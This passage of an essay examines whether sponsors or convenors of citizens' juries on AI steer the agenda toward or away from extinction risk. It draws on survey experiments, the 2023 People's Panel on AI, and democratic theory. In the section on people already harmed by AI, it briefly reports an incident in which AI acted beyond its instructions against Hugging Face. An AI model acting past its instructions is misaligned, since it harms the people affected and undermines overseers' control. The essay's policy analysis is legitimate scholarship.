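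The table shows how far the group that read about existential risk differed from the control group, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A dash means they reported no figure.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
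| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make participants think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made participants think it more capable. Whichever headlines they read, participants in the third experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and thought the immediate risks more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

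One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce the effect, but it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of a random one from each category. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though the title of their paper is slightly stronger than that.

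A participant in the experiment can give extinction a higher score without giving bias a lower one, but a jury deliberating over a weekend has limited time. A day on extinction would leave less for bias even if the jurors still cared about bias as much as they did at the start. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the finding weighs against distraction in individuals, but describes questions about funding, regulators' attention and agenda-setting by institutions as open.

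Jurors also do much more than read five headlines, and a day of argument might strengthen the effect or wipe it out. The control group read nothing, so a small part of the difference may come from reading any news about AI. The result is still modestly useful to convenors. Mentioning extinction in a briefing is unlikely to make people stop caring about discrimination, so fear of that is a poor reason to leave extinction out. Convenors would still have to decide separately how much time to give it.

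### What safety-minded people reply

The simplest reply to the critics is that extinction would be so bad that a small probability of it is no reason to change the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in answer to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle justifies giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't determine how much.

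According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, safety-minded people also feel that ethics-minded researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI with words such as "fearmongering" and "fetish" rather than sound arguments. Some say that they risk mockery and damage to their careers for raising the subject. According to the paper, the two sides disagree mainly about probability. The safety-minded generally think that developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while the ethics-minded consider this negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. If that is right, much of the dispute about sponsors' motives comes from this disagreement about facts, because a grant to prevent a disaster looks like propaganda to people who think the disaster is impossible and like public service to people who think it is probable.

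The Future of Life Institute says it is making existing concern visible, not creating it. It describes the debate on advanced AI as a "closed shop" of technology executives, policymakers and think tanks, and argues that lawmakers underestimate how worried their constituents are. The signatories of the open letter also complained that people were being shut out, though they thought those included talked about extinction too much. Both groups wanted more trade unionists and members of the public involved.

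Few of the documented official exercises gave catastrophic risk a session, but safety-minded organisations do not seem to have complained publicly that their concerns were ignored. They have instead criticised lawmakers, journalists and ethics-minded researchers, perhaps because they have paid little attention to citizens' juries.

They often reply that people can care about both kinds of risk. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI's doomsday risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results support this reply for individual opinions. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, and the open letter's signatories mentioned managing future risks. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the agenda extinction should take up than about whether it should be included.

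### Where steering would leave a mark

Funding is the first of the six points at which someone can set an agenda, and money from safety-minded donors has certainly reached at least one convenor. If the donors were steering the agenda, there should be some sign of it at the other five points.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 vote, the question favoured no particular danger, and an online vote gives a sponsor little opportunity to choose evidence and speakers. Any influence would most likely have come through the seed statements, but these covered a broad set of harms. The moderators deleted a call to abandon AI, which a sponsor trying to draw attention to extinction would have wanted to keep. The main recommendations did not mention AI takeover.

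There is no clear sign of steering at any of the five points. But this is evidence about only one convenor, and a donor's influence might appear only over several years, as a convenor learns which proposals win grants. Judging by what donors and convenors have published, the charge is true of some campaigns, which state their aims openly, but remains unproven for deliberative exercises.

That could change if a safety-minded foundation paid for an assembly on how fast companies should develop advanced AI. Landemore and Tang have proposed such an assembly, but without naming a sponsor of that kind. If the foundation applied the Future of Life Institute's condition, it would refuse to support anything "dismissive" of uncontrollable AI. The convenor could still ask an even-handed question and let participants write their own recommendations, but might hesitate to invite a computer scientist who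 thinks uncontrollable AI is a fantasy. Participants who heard only from worried experts would have little reason to suspect that anyone was missing.

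## Do ethics-minded convenors screen catastrophic risk out?

The best-documented test of whether ethics-minded convenors screen out catastrophic risk is the People's Panel on AI, which met in London during the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. On the first day, members wrote that they feared AI might get out of hand, but none of their seven recommendations mentions that fear. The convenor, Connected by Data, had criticised the summit's focus on extinction that same week. Despite this timing, most of the evidence suggests that nobody removed the fear on purpose. The programme seems to have included neither a specialist on the subject nor a group discussion of it, and members drafted their recommendations in a single morning, mostly on subjects they had heard more about. However, in one sentence of the published findings, the convenor seems to have gone further than the members did.

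### An accusation that nobody has printed

Safety-minded writers complain that ethics-minded researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI with ridicule, but none seems to have accused a convenor in print of keeping the subject from a jury. They could argue that people who regard extinction as a distraction choose the opening exercise, the witnesses and the facilitators. These people would treat a participant's fear of machines taking over as a misunderstanding and correct it. Participants who arrived knowing little would go home reassured, and the convenor would tell ministers that the public cares about jobs and social media. She could do all this in good faith, believing that the fear comes from films and that she is helping.

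The plainest published argument for leaving the subject out comes from industry. It appears in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper published in early 2024 by the organizers of a week of public events held alongside the summit. In the industry section, edited by the AI company Faculty, contributors accept that existential risks matter but say that these "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". They want the government to prioritize worries about present-day AI, partly to promote its adoption. The argument is poor, since ordinary people have no more personal influence over nuclear weapons or interest rates, and a jury exists to give them some. The paper also complicates the accusation against ethics-minded convenors, because companies with products to sell can have as much reason as campaigners to keep extinction out of public discussion.

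A jury may leave extinction out of its recommendations because it freely chose other priorities, or because the convenor screened the subject out, perhaps without noticing. Imagine two juries of 12, in each of which two members raise loss of control on the first morning. The first jury hears a specialist and a sceptic argue about it for an hour, discusses it, and votes ten to two to devote its recommendations to jobs. In the second, a facilitator says that chatbots can't do such things, no witness mentions the subject, and nobody proposes it on the last day. The two juries publish identical lists of recommendations.

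To distinguish a jury that weighed extinction risk and set it aside from one that never weighed it, a reader needs to know what participants feared before they heard any evidence, whether somebody competent made the case and answered questions, and whether the group compared the risk with other concerns before dropping it. If other concerns that got as little time also disappeared, the convenor probably had no special objection to discussing extinction. The convenor's intention matters for assigning blame, but not to a minister who wants to know whether a list without extinction reflects the public's judgement, because a jury that never weighed the risk made no judgement about it.

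### Who planned the week

In September 2023 a Connected by Data staff member circulated a note proposing that members of the public review the coming summit. The aim, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023), was to keep industry, government and "elite institutional voices" from shaping the debate alone. The summit was invitation-only, so the Panel would follow it through webcasts and official statements and attend the Fringe in person.

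The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for such exercises, chose the members at random to reflect the country by age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI and type of area. Twelve people joined the first video call, and 11 completed the week. They included retired engineers, carers and civil servants, and spent more than 30 hours on the Panel. Hopkins Van Mil, the research agency that later ran the Cambridge and Liverpool dialogues, facilitated the sessions.

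Mozilla's foundation was the main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate research programme, both at Cambridge, also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. None of these organisations works chiefly on catastrophic risk, and Mozilla had signed the open letter that called the summit "overly focused" on remote existential dangers. Connected by Data had coordinated that letter and, on the Tuesday of the summit week, ran a workshop where people drew up their own agenda for Bletchley Park. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, writes that he and many others had criticised the summit's narrow focus on "frontier" AI, the most advanced general-purpose models.

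So the convenor and its main funder had both taken a public position on a question the Panel might have considered. The Kavli Centre describes Connected by Data as a "campaign group". If a safety-minded foundation had paid for a jury in the same week it signed a call to pause AI, and the jury's convenor had organised that call, ethics-minded critics would reasonably have asked what protected the jurors from their hosts' opinions. The same question is fair here. One good protection is an adviser who disagrees with the convenor, but the three advisers who spoke at a later event about the Panel came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners, the consultancy that ran the Fringe.

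The remit was fairly open. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), members would examine how well the ideas at the summit and the Fringe fitted "the opportunities and risks they are most concerned about". Someone most concerned about extinction could have pursued that concern within this remit. According to Tennison and Davies's *Let's give people power over AI*, members had to summarise what they learned, assess it against their hopes and expectations, imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

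The third task visibly affected the recommendations. Four of the seven are largely about who should be involved: a global governing body that includes citizens, a British system with citizens at its heart, a continuing national conversation, and "inclusive collaboration". Tennison, who founded Connected by Data, and Davies, then its research and practice director, attribute this emphasis to members' experience on the Panel, which is plausible. But Connected by Data also exists to promote public participation. If its interests shaped the recommendations, they probably did so mainly by giving more space to participation, which would have left less for discrimination as much as for extinction.

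### What the members heard

Connected by Data asked the members on the video call which AI issues were already on their minds, and highlighted healthcare, which supplied many of the good examples, as well as social media algorithms and democracy. The organizers began the London sessions with AI that members already used without thinking about it, such as phones, smart speakers and job application sites. This is a sensible way to put newcomers at ease, but it also suggests that AI means consumer products.

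On the first day, members nevertheless wrote that they feared a future in which "AI gets out of hand", and that it might control "all aspects of our lives". Connected by Data's overview of the project, *People's Panel on AI*, lists three main subjects in that day's public bulletin: building public trust, making sense of AI, and privacy and data. The fear of AI getting out of hand had no heading of its own, though it could have come under the second.

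Tennison and Davies report that fear was the main emotion members associated with AI at the start. They blame accounts that present AI as brand new, complex and understood only by its makers, because these leave people feeling that technology is something others do to them. Their remedy was to have members try ChatGPT. Members found that its knowledge stopped at a certain date and that it could not tell them that day's weather. After seeing these limits, they felt more hopeful, and AI became "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield".

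That helps anyone who had imagined a mind inside the chatbot. But it was poor evidence about what later systems would do, just as AutoDraw had been for the RSA's jurors five years earlier, and chatbots now routinely look up the weather. It also doesn't answer the fear that AI might control "all aspects of our lives", which may be about employers, landlords and social media companies that rely on software. Such software can control much of a person's life even if it can't give the date.

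In its account of the later event, Connected by Data wrote that some members had started with "just uninformed 'fears' about 'robots taking over'". The post was meant to persuade sceptics that ordinary people can learn quickly, so the contrast between before and after made the process look good. But the quotation marks around "fears" suggest that the writer did not think these views worth recording. A facilitator who shared that attitude would probably not ask a frightened member what she expected to happen. There is no evidence that Hopkins Van Mil's facilitators shared it.

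On Wednesday members went to the Hopes and Fears Lab, a touring project of the Kavli Centre, where they talked one-to-one with scientists. This was probably the best opportunity of the week to ask about runaway AI, because nobody had set the topic, but it was also the hardest to build on, because 11 people had separate conversations.

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that on Thursday, the fullest day of the programme, members began with Fringe sessions on the future of work and then watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary, at which working groups reported their conclusions. One of these groups had discussed loss of control over frontier AI, so members may well have heard a short official account of it. The independent evaluator found that they did not discuss the summit's conclusions as a group. This matters because the Panel existed to review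 the summit, and the plenary was the only part of the week that dealt directly with the most advanced systems.

Afterwards the Panel questioned four experts about how government, industry and others should govern AI. They were Katie Arthur, from the government department that had organised the summit; Martin Tisné, from Luminate Strategic Initiatives; Jack Stilgoe, from the research programme Responsible AI UK; and Abigail Gilbert, from the Institute for the Future of Work. None represented an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk.

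Employers are a poor guide to experts' opinions, so it would be unfair to call the four speakers opponents of discussing catastrophic risk on that basis. That August, Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, had proposed in *Science* that AI be judged by a "Weizenbaum test", named after the computer scientist who built an early chatbot. It asks who benefits, who loses and whether the technology is reversible. These questions focus on real-world effects, which suits present harms. But the last one applies at least as well to a system that nobody can switch off, and a member worried about AI getting out of hand could have put it to all four speakers. However, no speaker was assigned to explain how that might happen, or why it might not.

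Some members told the evaluator that they found the Fringe sessions too positive. Partners of the Fringe included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Workday, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. Connected by Data recalls that Milltown Partners began with the aim of discussing AI's effects on society now, "rather than purely existential harms". Companies that wanted people to adopt AI and campaigners who wanted rules for existing uses could agree on that aim, and neither had much reason to put a session on extinction in the programme. However, the members' complaint suggests that ethics-minded campaigners did not dominate the week.

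### One worry, followed to the last day

Members ended Thursday by writing a postcard from 2028, describing a world in which AI was going well. They wrote about cancer research, automated cars, food security, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. The first item on the published list was that "the future is not frightening", thanks to good education about AI. Members were evidently still afraid, but in this exercise their fear appeared only as something that education would cure. A second postcard, from a 2028 in which AI was going badly, would have let them describe that fear. Members did discuss red lines during the week, and the published ones concern inequality, discriminatory profiling, abuse of personal data and the replacement of human contact.

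On Friday morning the Panel reviewed the summit and the Fringe and wrote its recommendations. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), members were glad to hear that governments at Bletchley had compared AI with nuclear power and airlines, which have strict safety systems. They wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists, current harms, and "Practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

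The members did raise a catastrophic risk on the last morning. It differed somewhat from the risk from the first day, because a weapon is dangerous when someone uses it as intended, whereas AI that gets out of hand is dangerous because nobody can direct it. Still, the request shows that the week had not persuaded them that such dangers were fantasy, and the convenor was willing to publish it. The table compares what happened to this worry and to several others.

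| Concern | Earlier in the week | Friday's review | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI getting out of hand | Written down on the first day | Not named; members wanted safety systems for AI as a possible weapon | Not named |
| Climate | A new theme on Wednesday | Wanted to hear more | Not named |
| Healthcare | Raised before the London sessions | Not listed | Not named |
| Social media | Raised before the London sessions | Wanted to hear more about its harms | An example in the one on public awareness |
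| Education | A new theme on Wednesday | Glad to have heard about it | Part of the one on public awareness |
| Jobs | Fringe sessions and a speaker on Thursday | Glad to have heard about it | A recommendation of its own |

Climate and healthcare dropped out of the recommendations, as did the fear of AI getting out of hand, even though ethics-minded campaigners care a great deal about AI's environmental impact. Job loss was the only specific harm to get a whole recommendation, and it had Fringe sessions, an expert in the room and an obvious remedy in training. Six concerns at one event can't prove a rule, but the pattern suggests that members recommended what they had heard most about. That is evidence against the idea that anyone singled out catastrophic risk. It also suggests that the recommendations weren't a free choice among all the members' worries, since the timetable had already favoured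 some of them.

Two recommendations might help with loss of control, though neither mentions it. Members wanted a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments and include the global South. They also wanted everyone involved to act transparently, and proposed something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect company secrets but be open to others after something went wrong.

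Neither goes far in that direction. The members said who should sit on the governing body but not what it could forbid, so it might set limits on dangerous models or only exchange reports. A flight recorder lets investigators learn from a crash and prevent the next one. That is valuable when accidents are small and frequent, as with a faulty benefits system, and would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack of 2026, but it is little use for an accident that nobody survives or can reverse. It is unclear from the recommendations whether the People's Panel wanted a power to halt advanced AI systems.

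One member told the evaluator they were surprised how few of the Panel's concerns had reached the recommendations. The remark covers concerns in general and comes from one person out of 11, but it shows that the loss was visible to a participant. The loss is probably due in part to the form of a recommendation, which asks for an action. A group with a few hours left will find it easier to agree on training for workers than on a remedy for a danger it has not discussed together. The Friday review was also a better outlet for unresolved worries, and some members may have thought it was enough.

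### Where the convenor's hand shows

Connected by Data edited the section on the People's Panel in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. The section groups members' concerns under trust, education, social media, work and meaningful regulation. It does not include the request for safety systems against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, which Davies had published on 3 November.

In the section, Connected by Data also writes that the test of government policy on AI "should not be 'Did we prevent the worst harms?'" but whether AI delivers public good against clear public priorities. It placed this directly under a quotation from a member who had asked, "Shouldn't we start from talking about what is good for society" instead of starting from technology. The member was talking about where a conversation should begin, not how to measure success. The statement rules out a measure that some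 members might well have wanted, since asking for practical safety systems against a weapon of mass destruction is asking a government to prevent the worst harms.

Members may have discussed the test and agreed with it, since the section draws on their deliberations. But the test isn't in their recommendations or the Friday review, and it closely resembles the convenor's published views. Tennison and Davies, for instance, write that accounts of AI must be "hopeful rather than fearful". A reader of the Fringe paper would take the statement for the opinion of 11 randomly chosen people. This happened after the members had gone home, and it is the closest the case comes to screening.

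### The case for free choice

The members themselves were largely responsible for turning away from the summit's agenda. They asked to look at safety from "the right end of the telescope", starting from the lives people want and then asking where AI fits. They said this unprompted, which shows some judgement about what matters. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023) describes their priority questions on Wednesday in the same terms, under the heading "can we flip the conversation?" Janet, one of the members, later recalled someone telling them that ordinary citizens can't understand AI. She answered that the Panel could still ask what value AI has and whether society wants it.

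Starting from society's interests still leaves room to discuss extinction, though, because survival is one of those interests. From that starting point, members could have asked which systems society should refuse to have at all, and some might have done so with more time or a speaker to prompt them.

When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, about 2% to 7% raise catastrophic risk. A randomly chosen group of 11 then has between a 20% and a 55% chance of including even one such person. An ordinary panel would probably have had at most one member who cared enough about extinction to bring it up, and one member can rarely get a recommendation adopted. One would therefore expect extinction to be absent from the list even if the convenor had been scrupulously neutral. But more people express concern when a pollster raises the subject. If around 60% are then concerned about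 losing control of AI, six or seven members might have been willing to consider a recommendation on it.

Connected by Data also faced practical limits. It did not control the Fringe programme, and it had no access to the summit beyond what the government broadcast. The project went from design to delivery in six weeks, which worried Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil at first, though she was satisfied with the result. By Thursday's bulletin, members had discussed AI for only about six hours, because they spent much of the week listening to other people. With so little time, some omissions were unavoidable.

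Connected by Data also didn't act like a convenor trying to hide catastrophic risk. It showed members the summit's closing plenary when it could have spent the time on another Fringe session. It published their request about weapons of mass destruction on the day they made it, and Davies ended that bulletin by asking whether the public could help future summits take safety seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term". The civil society groups that contributed to the Fringe paper, including Connected by Data, thought the new AI Safety Institute's focus on frontier AI was too narrow, but they asked it to widen its work, not to drop advanced systems. They also wanted laws that would let regulators demand information about AI and enforce their decisions, which are powers a regulator would need to address loss of control too.

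The evaluation deserves some weight for a similar reason. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for it and had a seat on the Panel's advisory group, so it was less independent than ideal. Yet the evaluator reported that members found the sessions too positive, felt that concerns were missing from the recommendations, and never discussed the summit's conclusions together. These findings are slightly embarrassing for the organisers, which makes them more believable than praise would have been.

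The evidence supports the claim that members freely chose where to begin and freely chose to give work its own recommendation. It doesn't show that they considered loss of control and ranked it lower, because they never had a discussion in which they could have done so. Half an hour set aside after the summit recording would have been enough to start one.

### A second dialogue by the same facilitators

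The ai@cam dialogues of September 2024 are a useful comparison because Hopkins Van Mil designed and ran them and ai@cam had been one of the Kavli Centre's partners in supporting the People's Panel. Their prepared list of issues excluded loss of control more thoroughly than anything in the London programme did. The conclusions in ai@cam (2024) fit the remit, among them that AI should be "a co-pilot, not a replacement" for public servants and that people want guardrails.

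But an outsider can see which concerns dropped out of the dialogues more easily than which dropped out of the Panel, because ai@cam published the concerns participants gave at the start and end of the day. A similar list for the People's Panel, with each member's main worry on Tuesday and again on Friday, would settle much of the argument about whether members' fear faded or they had no chance to express it.

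The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on the public good comes closer to giving participants an open choice. Participants saw economic growth through technology as only one part of the public good (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). They were willing to reject policymakers' preferred framing, which suggests that they would also have rejected an agenda that left out something they cared about strongly. But the Institute asked them about benefits to society, so someone who feared extinction would have had to change the subject to mention it.

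No ethics-minded convenor appears to have deliberately given catastrophic risk its own session. Connected by Data may be the first to face that choice directly, because it is helping to prepare the discussion material for the Citizens' Track on AI Governance. Community assemblies will use that material, and any omissions from it cannot be attributed to a Fringe programme.

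## What would a fair agenda be?

Anyone who accuses a sponsor of giving extinction too much time, or a convenor of shutting it out, must have some idea of how much time the subject deserves, but critics seldom state it. They might think that time should depend on the size of the danger, that people already harmed by AI should come first, that participants should choose for themselves, or that someone has to look after the interests of people who are not in the room. These four standards could lead to four very different timetables for the same jury.

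### Time in proportion to expected loss

Expected loss is calculated like the longtermists' expected value, but in deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives.

To turn that into a timetable, a convenor needs a comparable figure for the present harms on the programme. Suppose they do as much damage over the same period as one million deaths. This figure is invented, and converting lost homes and jobs into deaths is crude, but the method requires a common unit. The table divides a jury's 24 working hours over four days in proportion to the two losses.

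| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Time for extinction | Time for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 23 hours 58 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 21 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 11 minutes | 23 hours 49 minutes |

If the figure for present harms were ten million, extinction would get 44% of the time in the middle row instead of 89%, but the other two rows would barely change. The division of time therefore depends almost wholly on the probability, which is the number that safety-minded and ethics-minded people dispute.

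Forecasts do not settle what a fair agenda would be. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a tournament in which one group of forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another put it at 6%. Those figures cover all causes, so the part due to AI must be smaller. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk, complain that the media repeatedly report the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that some people would survive, so multiplying it by eight billion does not give the expected number of deaths.

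Very low estimates deserve suspicion too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an expert calculates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake and that the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in 1,000,000, and the expected loss rises from 8,000 lives to about 88,000. The chance of a mistake and the risk if there is one are both guesses, so the correction doesn't tell a convenor what number to use, but it shows that someone who dismisses extinction because its estimated probability is tiny has to be very sure of the argument for that estimate.

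Dividing time in proportion to expected loss is also an odd rule, because minimizing expected loss would mean spending each hour where discussion prevents the most harm. That might leave no time for an enormous danger that the jury could do nothing about. Allocating time by harm prevented is hard in practice, though, because nobody knows how many deaths an hour of a jury's time prevents.

### People whom AI has already harmed

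Someone wrongly refused a flat or a benefit because of faulty software has a claim on other people's attention that a possible future victim lacks. The harm has happened, somebody is responsible for it, and the victim may still be able to get a remedy. On this view, a convenor should deal with those claims before turning to dangers that may never arrive, however large. Defenders of this view don't need an estimate of extinction risk, which is an advantage because people disagree about that estimate.

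But applied strictly, the rule would put every precaution last. A city that followed it would compensate people injured in one bridge collapse before inspecting its other bridges. Most people would want the city to do both, and to inspect first if engineers had seen cracks.

A strict priority for existing victims would also not match the list of present harms. It would put people who expect to lose their work behind people who have already lost it, so some questions about employment would move down the agenda. Some questions about control would move near the top, because Hugging Face is already a victim of AI acting beyond its instructions. Existing harm is a good reason to make sure that victims are heard, but strict priority is a poor way to divide four days of deliberation.

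### The participants' own choice

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that people who govern themselves must also control what they decide about. His *On Democracy* (1998) lists members' final control of the agenda as one of five criteria for a democratic process. The others are equal opportunities for members to make their views known, equal votes, equal opportunities to learn about the options, and the inclusion of all or nearly all adults.

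Dahl explains the need for agenda control by imagining an association in which a few members believe that the largest property owners should always get their way. They know that nobody will agree to give the owners extra votes, so they propose that meetings discuss only what an executive committee puts on the agenda, and that only the largest owners may sit on the committee. Everyone could still speak, learn and vote as an equal, but no proposal that threatened the owners would come to a vote.

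Most deliberative exercises would fail this test. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood judge deliberative polls and similar exercises by Dahl's criteria and find that they have done poorly on control of the agenda. For example, British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform could recommend a new voting system but not a change to the legislature's 79 seats. That ruled out systems that need more seats to work well, including one that might have provided the strong local representation most assembly members seemed to want. O'Flynn and Sood blame this kind of restriction partly on funding, because organisations usually pay for an answer to a particular question.

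They also warn that pairing topics can bias a deliberation. An organisation with a hidden agenda against immigration might have participants discuss immigrants' rights alongside terrorism, while one with a hidden agenda in favour of it might pair them with globalisation. A convenor could do something similar with AI by scheduling the discussion of extinction straight after one on nuclear weapons or science fiction films.

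But Dahl gave final control of the agenda to the members of a democracy as a whole, not to 20 people drawn from it by lot. If an elected council asks a jury about housing software and the jurors decide to discuss extinction instead, they haven't obviously made the process more democratic, since other residents can vote out the council but not the jury. The criterion counts more heavily against an agenda set by a company or a private foundation, because the public chose neither.

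Letting jurors choose the topics raises another difficulty, which comes from Dahl's own criteria. They will pick from what they have already heard of if they choose on the first morning, or from what the organizers taught them if they wait until they have learned more. Dahl admits that his criteria sometimes conflict and that people then have to trade one against another. A convenor who simply hands over the agenda still makes that trade-off, because doing so favours whatever was in the news the week before.

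### Can leaving a topic out be neutral?

Dahl studied who held power in the American city of New Haven by looking at who won disputes over actual decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that this method captures only one of the two ways people use power. People use power openly when they take part in a decision that goes against somebody else. They also use it when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up, and those who do this most successfully leave no decision for a researcher to study.

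Dahl considered a commission that advised New Haven's mayor virtually powerless because it never proposed or vetoed anything important. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. They added that people can dominate without being conscious of it if nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Donors would fit this description if a convenor, without being told to, kept extinction or policing off the agenda to please them.

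An obvious weakness of the argument is that critics could blame hidden power for the lack of a session on any subject. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea confuses issues that somebody covertly keeps out with issues that drop out because of a general bias in how a society does things. Bachrach and Baratz had already narrowed their claim in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), a year after the first article. There they say power is exercised only when interests or values conflict and the weaker side gives way for fear of losing something. By that definition, a convenor who leaves out a topic that no participant, funder or critic ever wanted has not exercised power over anyone.

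Leaving a topic off an agenda is unfair if it misleads other people. The omission alone can't be unfair, because every agenda leaves out nearly everything. Nobody reads the ICO juries' votes on stroke diagnosis as a ranking of AI's dangers, so the absence of extinction from their agenda misled no one. But a national assembly that was asked "What should the government do about AI?" and never heard about extinction could mislead ministers, as the People's Panel's recommendations could. An assembly on the same question that heard only about extinction would be just as misleading about discrimination.

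Putting a topic on the agenda isn't neutral either, since participants will reasonably assume that a subject with its own session is worth their time. So when an assembly's question is broad, the convenor can't be neutral about whether to include extinction, but she can be open about her choice by stating in the report which topics the assembly didn't discuss and why.

### Should the public judge the experts' priorities?

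Cremer and Kemp apply the demand for democratic control to people concerned with safety. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential way of studying existential risk. Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain vast numbers of very happy beings, and that losing this future would be the worst thing that could happen. Under the best-known definition of existential catastrophe, a world that stayed peaceful and equal for a billion years but stopped inventing things would count as one, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

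Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and this approach is a form of consequentialism. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the field receives a good deal of money from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp therefore want deliberative assemblies to consider the field's policy recommendations, and ordinary citizens to approve them, because citizens will bear the risks.

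So they only partly support either side. They share the critics' suspicion of wealthy funders and speculative arguments, but they call the study of human extinction vital and would bring it to the public. A convenor who left extinction off the agenda because only an elite cares about it would do the opposite of what they recommend.

One of Cremer and Kemp's reasons is that ordinary people would restrain extreme proposals. Their example is Nick Bostrom's discussion of tags with cameras and microphones, which everyone would wear so that officials could stop anyone about to misuse a catastrophic technology. This argument is persuasive, and it applies whatever the probability of extinction. Another reason is that diverse groups make better judgements than groups of similar experts. This is less convincing here, because the research behind it is about solving problems, where people can usually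 recognise a better answer when somebody suggests one. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction that way. Cremer and Kemp also treat the common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms as a sign that the public takes catastrophes seriously. A sceptic could treat it as evidence that assemblies exaggerate unfamiliar dangers.

One reader who debated the paper online proposed testing whether a citizens' assembly, given evidence by Open Philanthropy's staff, would divide the foundation's spending on existential risk very differently from the staff themselves. The reader reasoned that if the case for such spending is strong, a random group of people ought to find it convincing, and if they don't, the foundation should want to know why. Cremer and Kemp calculate that the foundation had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI by December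 2021, though not all of this concerned existential risk.

Another reader thought the experiment would waste money that could do more good elsewhere, and expected an assembly to cut funding for work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. They also said that fixing the assembly's aims in advance seemed undemocratic. The first reader replied that every assembly needs a question to start from, that the prediction of cuts was only a guess, and that the assembly's success shouldn't be judged by whether it agreed with the foundation's present choices.

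The objection about aims is the better one, although not for the reason given. An assembly that can only divide a budget for existential risk can't recommend giving the money to victims of discrimination instead, so it couldn't test whether extinction deserves priority over present harms. If the foundation's staff were also the only witnesses, the result would show how persuasive they are. A fairer experiment would let the assembly move money between existential risk and present harms, and hear from people who think the foundation is wrong. Even then, a donor might fairly claim the right to decide how to spend a private fortune, whereas the public has a much stronger claim over rules that everyone must obey.

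### People who are not in the room

Every deliberation affects people who have no part in it. The organizers of a deliberative poll on school reform in Northern Ireland invited only parents of school-age children, and O'Flynn and Sood point out that this left out adults who planned to have children later. Polls that recruit by dialling landlines cannot reach prisoners or homeless people, some of whom may depend heavily on automated decisions about parole or benefits. John Stuart Mill thought that a group in power will overlook the interests of those it excludes, even if it intends them no harm. This risk is a reason to bring up discrimination even when no juror has suffered it.

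Future generations can't attend either, which is also a reason to bring up extinction. But "future generations" can mean people who will be born whatever happens, and who will have to live with the AI systems and laws people create now. Hardly anyone denies that their interests count. They have a stake in loss of control, since they might inherit systems that nobody can correct, and in discrimination, since they might inherit a society that has come to accept it. The phrase can also mean people who would never exist if humanity died out, and whether their absence is a loss to anybody is a much harder question.

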